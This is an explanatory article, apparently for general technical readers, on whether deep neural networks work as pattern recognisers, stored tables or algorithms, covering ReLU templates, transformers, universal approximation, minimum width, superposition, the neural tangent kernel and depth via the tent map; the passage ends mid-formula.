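# Are deep neural networks pattern recognisers? How depth and width shape what they learn

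## What a layer computes, and three ways to describe a trained network

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that processes its input in successive layers, using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights from examples. These networks label photographs, transcribe speech, play games and, as large language models, produce text one piece at a time. People often describe them as pattern recognisers, which compare an input with templates acquired in training and return the answer for the best match. Whether that description is right depends on what happens between input and output, and the parts are simple enough to explain one by one.

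### Units, layers and training

The smallest part of a network is the unit. It multiplies each number in a list of inputs by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a non-linear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's weights act as a template, because the weighted sum is large when high inputs are multiplied by high weights and low inputs by low or negative ones.

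Take a unit whose input is a patch of nine pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white). Its weights form a template for a vertical edge, dark on the left and bright on the right, and its bias is −5.

| | Template | Patch with an edge | Patch without an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 9 | 8, 9, 8 |
| Middle row | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 8 | 9, 8, 9 |
| Bottom row | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 9 | 8, 8, 9 |
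| Weighted sum | | 24 | 1 |
| After the bias | | 19 | −4 |
| After ReLU | | 19 | 0 |

The unit is active on the first patch and outputs zero on the second, although the second is brighter overall. A mirror image of the edge, bright on the left, has a weighted sum of −24 and also produces zero. Halving every brightness in the edge patch halves the weighted sum to 12 and gives an output of 7, so the output depends on the strength of the input as well as its shape.

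A layer is a set of units that work in parallel on the previous layer's output. Width is the number of units in a layer. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through in sequence, and one run through all of them is a forward pass. Depth is useful because of the non-linear function. Without it, a layer with weights W₂ on top of a layer with weights W₁ would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, and a single layer can do that. *The many faces of deep learning* (Vicente, 2019) describes layers geometrically, treating each input as a point in space and the data as a cloud of points. The weighted sums stretch and compress the cloud, the biases shift it, and the non-linear function bends or folds it. Each layer folds the previous layer's result again, until a flat surface can separate the classes.

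Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, measures the output's error with a loss function, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. The examples specify the answer for each input but not how to compute it, so people who train a network do not necessarily know how it arrives at its answers.

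### The transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A transformer's width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP ("multi-layer perceptron"). Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's residual stream by learned weights to get a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query entry by entry with another's key and summing the products gives a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights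 of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the weighted average of the values. The MLP, a small network of the kind above with one wide layer of non-linear units, then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. A language model makes one forward pass for each token it produces.

Unlike a fixed template, attention lets the content of the text determine which tokens exchange information. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares attention to memory addressing in a conventional computer, where the information at one location can direct the machine to another.

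### The exact sense in which a ReLU network matches templates

The template account is literally true of a single unit, but it holds in a weaker sense for a network of several layers. Suppose that the first layer contains the edge unit and another unit with the opposite weights (1, 0, −1) and the same bias, and that a unit in the second layer adds their outputs. This network detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright, and outputs 19 for both the edge patch and its mirror image. No single template can do this and still output zero for patches without an edge. If the two patches are averaged pixel by pixel, the left and right columns become equal, so both first-layer units output zero, and so does the network. A single template with a bias would output 19 for the average patch, because its output for an average of two patches is the average of its outputs for each.

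For any one patch, though, the network does act as a single template. On the edge patch only the first unit is active, and the output is the match with (−1, 0, 1) minus 5. On the mirror image only the twin is active, and the template is (1, 0, −1). On the patch without an edge neither is active and the template is blank. The general formula for one layer of ReLU units and an output layer is

output = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

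where x is the input, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is active on x and a 0 for every other unit. Multiplied out, this becomes A(x)x + b(x), with A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁ and b(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂. Every further layer contributes another matrix of weights and another matrix of ones and zeros.

In *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) derived this form for a large class of deep networks. In a network that classifies images, A(x) has one row per class and each row has one weight per input pixel, so each row is an image-shaped template that the network in effect compares with the input. In a section titled "DNs are Template Matching Machines", the preprint, *Mad Max* (2018), identifies each template with the gradient of its class score, which is how much the score would rise for a small increase in each pixel. The templates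 stay the same while the same units are active, so the space of possible inputs divides into regions, each with one set of templates.

The result is exact, but it does not settle the question, because A(x) depends on x, and finding which template applies to an input requires running the network on it. A network that sorts numbers is an example. The larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b) and the smaller is a − ReLU(a − b), so a few units can put a pair in order, and a fixed arrangement of 45 such comparisons sorts any list of ten numbers. The formula also applies to this network, with A(x) as the rearrangement that moves each number in the list to its place. Ten numbers can be rearranged in 3,628,800 ways, so it is correct to describe the network as a matcher of 3,628,800 templates, but this leaves out the sorting algorithm, made up of the 45 comparisons, that determines which template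 applies.

For transformers, the formula of Balestriero and Baraniuk is only a first-order approximation, accurate for small changes around one input. The softmax weights in attention depend on products of queries and keys, which both depend on the input, and these weights multiply values that also depend on the input. The resulting function is curved, so no template stays constant over a region.

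### Pattern recogniser, stored table or algorithm

Adding whole numbers shows how three descriptions of a trained network differ: a stored table, a pattern recogniser and an algorithm. A network that works as a stored table returns 791 for 412 + 379 because that sum occurred in training, and it has no rule for new sums. A pattern recogniser matches the input against learned templates and returns the answers that go with them. One template might respond to the final digits 2 and 9 and favour answers that end in 1, while another responds to two numbers near 400 and favours answers near 800. Such templates work for many sums that never occurred in training, but fail where none of them fits well. An algorithm is a sequence of steps with intermediate results that gives the right answer on every input of its kind. The familiar algorithm for addition adds the digits column by column from the right,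 carrying when needed.

Each description has a trivial version that fits any network, so the descriptions are informative only when they make different predictions. A table can record any network's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. The template formula covers every ReLU network, including the one that sorts. Every forward pass is a sequence of steps, so a complete trace of the arithmetic can always serve as an explanation of the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this trace the "straightforward explanation" and adds that it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

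The three descriptions differ most clearly in what they predict for inputs unlike the training data. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, few enough for a large network to store, but about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many for any network to store. Success on random ten-digit sums therefore rules out a stored table, and success on sums longer than any in training is evidence against templates tied to particular lengths. It is harder to tell which inputs are new to language models, because developers routinely train them on trillions of tokens.

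Intermediate results give a more direct test. If a network follows certain steps, some part of its activity should hold the result of each step, and altering that part should change the output in the way the algorithm predicts. For example, suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One simple algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. When the first pair matches and the second does not, the answer is "no". We can then overwrite the activity that supposedly holds the first result with the corresponding activity from a run in which the first pair did not match. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "yes". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines an algorithm as describing a network if the two behave alike under such interventions. The paper also notes that the weights of a network trained on this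 kind of equality task give no insight by themselves into whether it implements the algorithm, which is a good reason to test it by intervening.

If a language model represented a sentence as the plain sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether models instead combine each word's vector with a vector for its role, such as subject or object, and add up the combinations. They fitted an equation of this form to the internal vectors of seven language models, and the models' behaviour remained largely unchanged when the equation's vectors replaced the originals. When the researchers moved "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved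 as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for word-role combinations missing from the data used to fit it, which a separate stored entry for every word in every role would not explain. These results show what the vectors hold, but not how later layers process them. A system could have orderly representations and still process them by rules of thumb, patterns that give the right answer on only part of the input range.

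The remaining source of evidence is how errors grow with problem size. A network that carries out an algorithm with a 1% chance of a slip at each step solves about 90% of ten-step problems and about 37% of hundred-step problems. Its accuracy declines smoothly as the number of steps grows. A stored table fails abruptly outside its training set. A pattern recogniser's errors should depend more on how familiar a problem looks than on its length, so it should also fail on short problems that look unusual. Failure on long problems therefore does not by itself rule out an algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues make a similar point about people, who lose track of sentences with several levels of nested clauses. One established explanation is that they know the rule but run out of memory.

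### The main positions

The best-known statement of the pattern-recognition view comes from cognitive science. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguished two approaches to intelligence. In statistical pattern recognition, learning means finding features that predict a label or a reward. In model building, it means constructing a causal model of the world that can be used to explain, imagine and plan. They classed the large networks of the time mostly as pattern recognition.

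Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. The deep Q-network, a system that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, had about 924 hours of game experience and scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 96%, so the score was already a weak argument in 2016. Flexibility was a stronger one. A person who understands Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score or touch every floe exactly once, but Lake and colleagues expected the network to fail without retraining if anyone changed its goal or even just the colours of the objects. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game, while the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that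 this prior knowledge was what machines lacked. They also granted that neural networks are compatible with model building in principle, and limited their claim to what networks had learned by then and the kind of training they had learned it from.

Nine years later, Lake co-wrote a paper with Griffiths and colleagues that takes a different view of newer systems. They argue that modern networks meet the standards that cognitive scientists have used to infer symbolic processing in humans, such as the ability to recombine known parts. About 67% of the sentences generated by the 2019 language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data. Griffiths and colleagues also list failures that look piecemeal. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They reconcile these findings by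 separating the problem a system solves from the method it uses. Rules of logic or grammar may describe the problem well, while the network approximates the answers by a different kind of method. If that is right, good performance on new inputs is not enough to establish which steps a network takes.

A bolder hypothesis among researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is that deep learning amounts to program synthesis: training in effect searches for a short program that accounts for the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every program consistent with the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out, and gradient descent works very differently, but the hypothesis is that both reach the same kind of result. "Program" here means a composition of simple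 pieces, each of which takes in only a few values. Without that restriction, a single piece could take in the whole input and simply be a lookup table.

Some support for the view that networks learn programs comes from case studies, including a small transformer that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition and an image network that builds a car detector from detectors for wheels and windows. There is also indirect evidence from image networks large enough to memorise randomly assigned labels. When the labels are correct, such a network learns something that works on new images. Since it could have memorised the correct labels too, something in training must favour solutions that generalise, and a preference for short programs would explain this. The case studies show only that networks can learn algorithms, not that they usually do, and examples with such complete explanations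 are rare. The theory also has gaps. Programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so a network that uses a subroutine can be changed gradually into one that doesn't, with no identifiable point at which the program changes. Nobody has yet explained why gradient descent should prefer short programs.

An older dispute in cognitive science, over what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, underlies all this. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, illustrates it with a network that maps 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and add two, or add one and double the sum. Under the standard proposal, parts of the network must correspond to steps of the algorithm, so a network that computes 2(x + 1) must have a part that represents x + 1. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also assumes that different parts of a network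 learn different steps of a "neural algorithm". Morrison objects that researchers have found such parts for only a handful of tasks. A rival proposal uses only the network's inputs and outputs, including its outputs for new inputs, so it cannot distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that networks do not implement algorithms at all.

To search a network for the parts of an algorithm, a researcher has to say which activity corresponds to which step, and that correspondence may itself be a complicated function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if any function is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In experiments, flexible correspondences predicted the effect of interventions with over 80% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights. The proof does not hold if the correspondence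 has to be linear, but a linear correspondence can miss results that a network stores in a non-linear form. McCoy and colleagues make the safer choice, since their equation uses a linear map plus a constant to reach the network's vectors.

Morrison proposes identifying a network's algorithm by how fast the network learns other mappings. A network that computes 2x + 2 by doubling first needs one adjustment to compute 4x + 2, while a network that adds first needs two. For 4x + 4, the counts are reversed. He trained two small networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on 2x + 2 and then retrained them on six related mappings. One was faster at mappings such as 4x + 4 and the other at mappings such as 4x + 2, so by his criterion they had learned different algorithms for the same task. Morrison accepts that, by this criterion, a network's algorithm depends partly on its learning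 rule and training data. The test also requires retraining the network many times, which takes little compute for a network with a few dozen units but a lot for a large language model. Intervening on intermediate results needs only forward passes.

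## How width sets the number of features a layer can hold

A network's size limits what it can represent, which partly determines whether the trained network stores a table, matches patterns or follows an algorithm. A single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. It is harder to determine how much width a task needs and how training uses that width.

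### One wide layer can approximate any continuous function

The universal approximation theorem dates from 1989 and covers networks with one hidden layer. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then there is some number N of units, and some choice of weights, for which

g(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

stays within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region. Here σ is the non-linear function and w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, give the condition on σ: it must be continuous and must not be a polynomial. ReLU qualifies. If σ squared its input instead, a network with one hidden layer could compute only quadratic functions, whatever its width.

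With one input, a simple construction proves the theorem for ReLU. Three units make a triangular bump of height 1, centred on a, that falls to zero at a distance h on either side:

bump(x) = [ReLU(x − a + h) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − h)] / h

The first unit starts the rise at a − h, the second turns it into a fall at a, and the third levels it off at a + h. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, we can place bumps at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with h = 0.1, and multiply each bump by the value of x² at its centre. At x = 0.35 the bumps at 0.3 and 0.4 both have height 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.125. The true value is 0.1225, so the error is 0.0025, and it is never larger than this between 0 and 1. Neighbouring bumps can share units, so 12 units are enough. Doubling the number of bumps would cut the largest error to a quarter.

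With several inputs, a sum of waves can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Each wave varies in only one direction, so units whose weights all point in that direction can produce it, as in the one-input construction. But the number of waves multiplies with each added input. If each input needs ten frequencies, two inputs need 100 combinations and ten inputs need ten billion. The theorem sets no limit on N, and Lu, Pu and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, note that N can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

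The bump network works much like a lookup table. Each bump stores one value of the function, and the network blends neighbouring values. It fails outside the range the bumps cover. For example, no bump reaches x = 2, so the network outputs 0 there instead of 4. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a bounded region.

The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) pointed out in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that researchers had long known that wide networks could approximate any function, but did not know what training converges to. So we cannot tell from the theorem whether a trained network will resemble the bump construction or something more general.

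### How narrow a deep network can be

Extra layers can replace width, but only down to a limit. Lu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with n inputs and width n + 4 can approximate any function with a finite integral, given enough layers. They measured error as the total area between the function and the network's output, rather than the largest gap. Their proof builds the network as a chain of blocks, one for each small box in the input space. In every layer, n units carry the inputs forward unchanged, two hold the running total from earlier blocks, and two work on the current box. Whereas a wide network computes all its bumps at once, this narrow one processes its boxes in sequence, using 4n + 1 layers for each.

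This is no longer possible at width n. Lu and colleagues showed that, over the whole of n-dimensional space, a width-n network's error is either infinite or equal to that of a network that always outputs zero. A network of width n − 1 fails because its first layer turns n numbers into n − 1 weighted sums, so the input can change in some direction without changing any of them. The output then stays the same even where the target function changes.

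A network with two inputs and two units per layer illustrates the limits of width n. It can rotate, stretch and flatten the plane, but it cannot fold one part over another, because a fold needs two units for the same direction, as in |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A point at the centre of a ring therefore stays inside the ring or ends up on it, and no final weighted sum can give the centre a higher value than every point of the ring. A third unit makes this possible by lifting the centre out of the plane. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves by a topological argument that networks with n inputs and one output need at least n + 1 units per layer for every continuous activation function that never changes direction, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

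Park and colleagues found the first exact minimum width for universal approximation. A ReLU network with n inputs and k outputs needs a width equal to the larger of n + 1 and k. Their construction has three parts. The first rounds each input and joins the digits into a single number, so 0.37 and 0.82 become 0.3782 (the proof uses binary digits). The second, which is two units wide, maps that number to another that encodes the answer. The third unpacks the answer into k outputs. This universal approximator is therefore a stored table, with an entry in its second part for every possible rounded input.

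The exact minimum width depends on how we measure error and on the range of inputs. Kim, Min and Park (2023) found in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* that the minimum can be one unit smaller on a bounded region than on the whole space. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact minimum for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

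| Error | Inputs and outputs | Activation | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n inputs from the whole space, k outputs | ReLU | larger of n + 1 and k | Park and colleagues |
| Total | n inputs from a bounded region, k outputs | ReLU | largest of n, k and 2 | Kim and colleagues |
| Largest | n inputs from a bounded region, one output | Leaky ReLU | n + 1 | *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* |
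| Largest | one input between 0 and 1, two outputs | ReLU | 3 | Park and colleagues |

Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, proved that a width of 2n + 1 or k, whichever is larger, is enough for ELU and SELU, two smoother relatives of ReLU. All these figures apply to fully connected networks that must be able to approximate every function of a given class. A particular task may need far less width. For example, a single unit can add up a thousand positive inputs.

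A network above the minimum width may still need many more layers to make up for being narrow. Lu and colleagues constructed networks of width 2k² and depth 3 that no network of width k^1.5 and depth k + 2 can approximate closely, if its weights stay within a fixed range. The extra depth required by this result grows only as a power of k, whereas removing layers can make the number of units needed grow exponentially. They could not prove that an increase of this kind is always enough, so they tested small networks. Networks of width 34 and depth 7 learned to imitate random networks of width 50 and depth 3 with an average squared error of 0.0013 for one input and 0.0080 for two. The experiments used at most two inputs, so they are weak evidence about networks with thousands.

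### Superposition

The minimum-width theorems concern what networks can do with unlimited layers. In a trained network of ordinary depth, width also limits how much information a layer can pass on. A layer of width m outputs m numbers, one per unit, and single units in language models often respond to several unrelated properties. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by treating each feature as a direction in the layer's activity. A feature with direction w and value 0.8 contributes 0.8w to the activity. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, but many more can be nearly at right angles. A layer can use these extra directions to hold more than m features, which is called superposition.

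The number of features a layer can hold depends on how sparse they are. Most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and few patches of an image contain a dog's head. A layer with only one dimension can store two features, x₁ and x₂, as h = x₁ − x₂. If at most one of them is active at a time, the next layer can recover them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

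| x₁ | x₂ | Stored value h | Recovered x₁ | Recovered x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme fails only when both features are present, which happens on 1% of inputs if each is independently present on 10%. A layer that stored x₁ alone would lose x₂ on 10% of inputs. The scheme needs ReLU because without it, the second row would recover x₁ as −0.8 instead of 0, an error that Elhage and colleagues call interference.

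"Toy Models of Superposition" tested whether training produces such arrangements, using networks that compress n features into m dimensions as h = Wx and then reconstruct them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. In the artificial training data, each feature was zero with a set probability, which varied between experiments, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features and two dimensions, the solution depended on how often features were zero. When they were never zero, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

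Interference comes from the overlap between the pentagon's directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by about 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If one feature is present with value 1, the network's reconstruction before ReLU contains 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU removes the negative values. A small negative bias can reduce the 0.31, and the network makes its directions slightly longer to compensate.

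For a version without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues describe the loss approximately as

L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In the linear version, the interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth, so the network never stores more than m. With ReLU, negative overlaps cost nothing when only one feature is present. This explains why the trained networks often chose opposite directions. Features that never occurred together also tended to take opposite directions, while features that always occurred together took directions at right angles where possible.

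Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of features in superposition, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks, whose features are unknown and vary in importance and frequency.

Superposition makes it harder to describe a single unit as a template matcher, because its template may combine several unrelated patterns. The meaningful pattern is a direction spread over many units, and a unit in the next layer can detect it by using that direction as its own weights. This detection step is template matching, but the feature being detected may be a complicated non-linear function of the original input, and earlier layers could have computed it by any method.

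### How interference falls with width

How many features a layer can hold before interference becomes a problem depends on how much their directions overlap. If the first axis in m dimensions points along one unit vector, the overlap between that vector and a second unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so if the vector is random, each square is 1/m on average and the typical overlap is 1/√m. This is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

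The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows much faster than the width. The probability that two random unit vectors in m dimensions overlap by more than δ is at most 2e^(−mδ²/2). So among 25,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, we should expect fewer than one pair to overlap by more than 0.1. In 8,192 dimensions, the same holds for 700 million vectors. The number of features present at once is more tightly limited, because their interference adds up. If s features of value 1 are present in random directions, their typical interference with another feature is about √(s/m). In 4,096 dimensions, this is roughly 0.1 for 40 features and 0.3 for 400.

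Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* whether this geometry explains why wider language models make better predictions. They used nearly the same network as Elhage and colleagues, with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions, and made some features more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights at every step. Positive weight decay made the network drop rare features, while negative weight decay pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, so that the network represented all the features in overlapping directions.

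With little superposition, the error came almost entirely from features the network had dropped, so the benefit of extra width depended on how common those features were. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, doubling the width should in theory cut the error by only about 13%. With strong superposition, the error in the large networks was roughly proportional to 1/m for all three frequency distributions tested. The fitted powers of 1/m were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, so doubling the width cut the error by about half. In smaller networks, the error fell faster than 1/m when the frequencies were very unequal.

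Liu and colleagues then examined the open language model families OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the weights the model uses to score that token as the next one. The models have many more tokens than dimensions, yet no token's weights had shrunk to zero, which was the sign of strong superposition in the smaller networks. The mean squared overlap between tokens roughly followed 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Fitting the prediction loss to C/m^α plus a constant gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

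The link to language models is suggestive but has other possible explanations. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps alone are not evidence that training arranged the tokens well. Larger models in these families usually have more layers too, so the fit cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that errors from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates when developers increase both. Tokens are also only the simplest candidates for features, and the artificial network has no transformer layers.

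Widening a transformer also takes many weights. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that the number of weights is roughly proportional to depth times width squared. Doubling the width without adding weights would therefore leave only a quarter of the layers to process the features.

### What happens when width goes to infinity

Infinitely wide networks are easier to analyse than finite ones, and they give the clearest case in which a network is a pattern recogniser. Let f(x) be a network's output and err(x′) its output minus the target on a training example x′. A gradient step on this example changes the weights by −η·err(x′)·∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists how much the output on x′ would rise for a small increase in each weight. To a first approximation, the output on any other input x changes by

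−η·err(x′)·K(x, x′), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are. Under this one, two inputs are similar if the same changes in the weights would affect the network's outputs for both in the same way. In a finite network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a particular scaling of the weights, K stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. In that limit, K depends on the network's depth, the non-linear function and the spread of the initial weights, but not on the training data.

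Training in this limit only decides how much weight each example gets. If the initial output is zero, the trained network computes

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

with one term per training example. Suppose that there are two examples, a photograph of a dog with target 1 and one of a cat with target −1. Each has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other, so training sets a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. A new photograph with a similarity of 0.8 to the dog and 0.3 to the cat gets an output of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is pattern recognition in a very strict sense. The templates are the training examples, and the network's architecture and initial weights fix the measure of similarity before training begins.

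The features barely change because small changes across many units are enough to change the network's output. In this scaling, the network multiplies the outputs of n hidden units by random weights of size about 1, adds them up, and divides the total by √n. If each unit's output changes by about 1/√n in the helpful direction, the n changes add up to about √n, and the final output changes by about 1. With 10,000 units, each one has to change by only about 0.01. Jacot and colleagues note that these small changes are significant together, so the lower layers do contribute to learning.

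This behaviour can also arise without great width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model with adjustable parameters can behave this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor. Small weight changes are then enough to fit the data, and the model acts like its linear approximation around the starting weights. A two-layer ReLU network also trained this way when its random initial weights were large.

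Other scalings lead to a different limit. If the network divides the total by n instead of √n, changes of 1/√n per unit barely affect the output. Each unit has to change by an amount that does not shrink with width, and a suitably larger learning rate makes this possible. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied a family of scalings that specify how the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rate depend on width. They proved that every scaling that keeps training stable and lets the network's function change leads either to a fixed kernel or to learned features, but not both. The usual settings in software lead to the kernel limit when the learning rate shrinks as 1/width to keep training stable. This result applies to infinite width, and ordinary networks with these settings can still learn features.

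Yang and Hu compared the kernel limit and the feature-learning limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words around it. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit they formed separate groups. The second was Omniglot, in which a model must learn to classify handwritten characters from a few examples of each. On both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better than both the kernel and finite networks. The finite networks came closer to its performance as their width increased.

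These results are strong evidence against the kernel limit as a general account of deep learning. Language models train on large amounts of text and then reuse what they learned on other tasks, but in the kernel limit the last layer's features stay essentially as random as they were before training. In the feature-learning limit, training can change which inputs the network treats as similar. A network with learned features may still work by comparing patterns, or it may use those features as intermediate results in an algorithm. Both limits keep the number of layers fixed as the width grows, so they do not show what a network gains from more layers.

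## How depth lets a network build on its own earlier results

Units in later layers can use results that earlier layers have computed. For some functions, this lets a small deep network compute what would otherwise require an enormous single hidden layer. Mathematicians have proved several theorems of this kind, but it is less clear how often training finds the networks that the proofs describe.

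### Counting linear pieces

A ReLU network's function is made of linear pieces, one for each region of inputs where its templates stay constant. The number of pieces roughly measures how complicated the function can be.

With two inputs, each first-layer unit is active on one side of a straight line and outputs zero on the other. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second crosses it and splits both, making four. The third crosses both earlier lines, which divide it into three segments, and each segment splits one region in two. Three units therefore make at most seven regions, although they have eight combinations of active and inactive. For m units and n inputs, the maximum is

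C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. As Hanin and Rolnick (2019) point out in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a layer with randomly chosen weights reaches this number. With two inputs, 100 units make 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions. With one input, each unit switches on or off at a single point, so m units make m + 1 pieces.

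Units in later layers are less restricted, because their boundaries can bend. Within one region of the first layer, a second-layer unit receives a linear function of the input, so its boundary there is straight. But the boundary can bend wherever it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit. With one input, a second-layer unit can switch on and off several times as the input increases.

### The tent map

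Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used a very simple function to show how much this freedom is worth. The tent map is

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0. In effect it folds the interval in half, so that 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. Whatever the next layer does to 0.6, it does for both inputs at once. A second tent map turns 0.6 into 0.8, and also turns 0.4 into 0.8, so four inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8) now share a value.

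Each further tent map doubles the number of pieces but adds only one layer of two units, because the next layer can include the factors 2 and −4 in its weights. In the tenth layer, one of the two units switches on or off at 512 points. A network with a single hidden layer needs a separate unit for each of those points.

| Tent maps in sequence | Units | Linear pieces | Units needed in one hidden layer |
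|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,575 |

Adding two functions with p and q pieces gives at most p + q pieces, while applying one to the output of the other can give as many as p × q. Telgarsky used this to show that l layers of m ReLU units produce at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

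A shallow network has the same problem even when an approximation is enough. Suppose that 1,024 evenly spaced points have alternating labels, 0 and 1. Ten tent maps in sequence classify all of them correctly. A function with p pieces crosses the threshold of 1/2 fewer than 2p times, so it splits the points into at most 2p runs with the same predicted label. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of the predictions are wrong. A single hidden layer of 127 units therefore misclassifies at least a sixth of the points.

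The tent map is also useful for computing smoother functions. For x between 0 and 1,

x² ≈ x − t(x)/4 − t(t(x))/16 − t(t(t(x)))/64 − …

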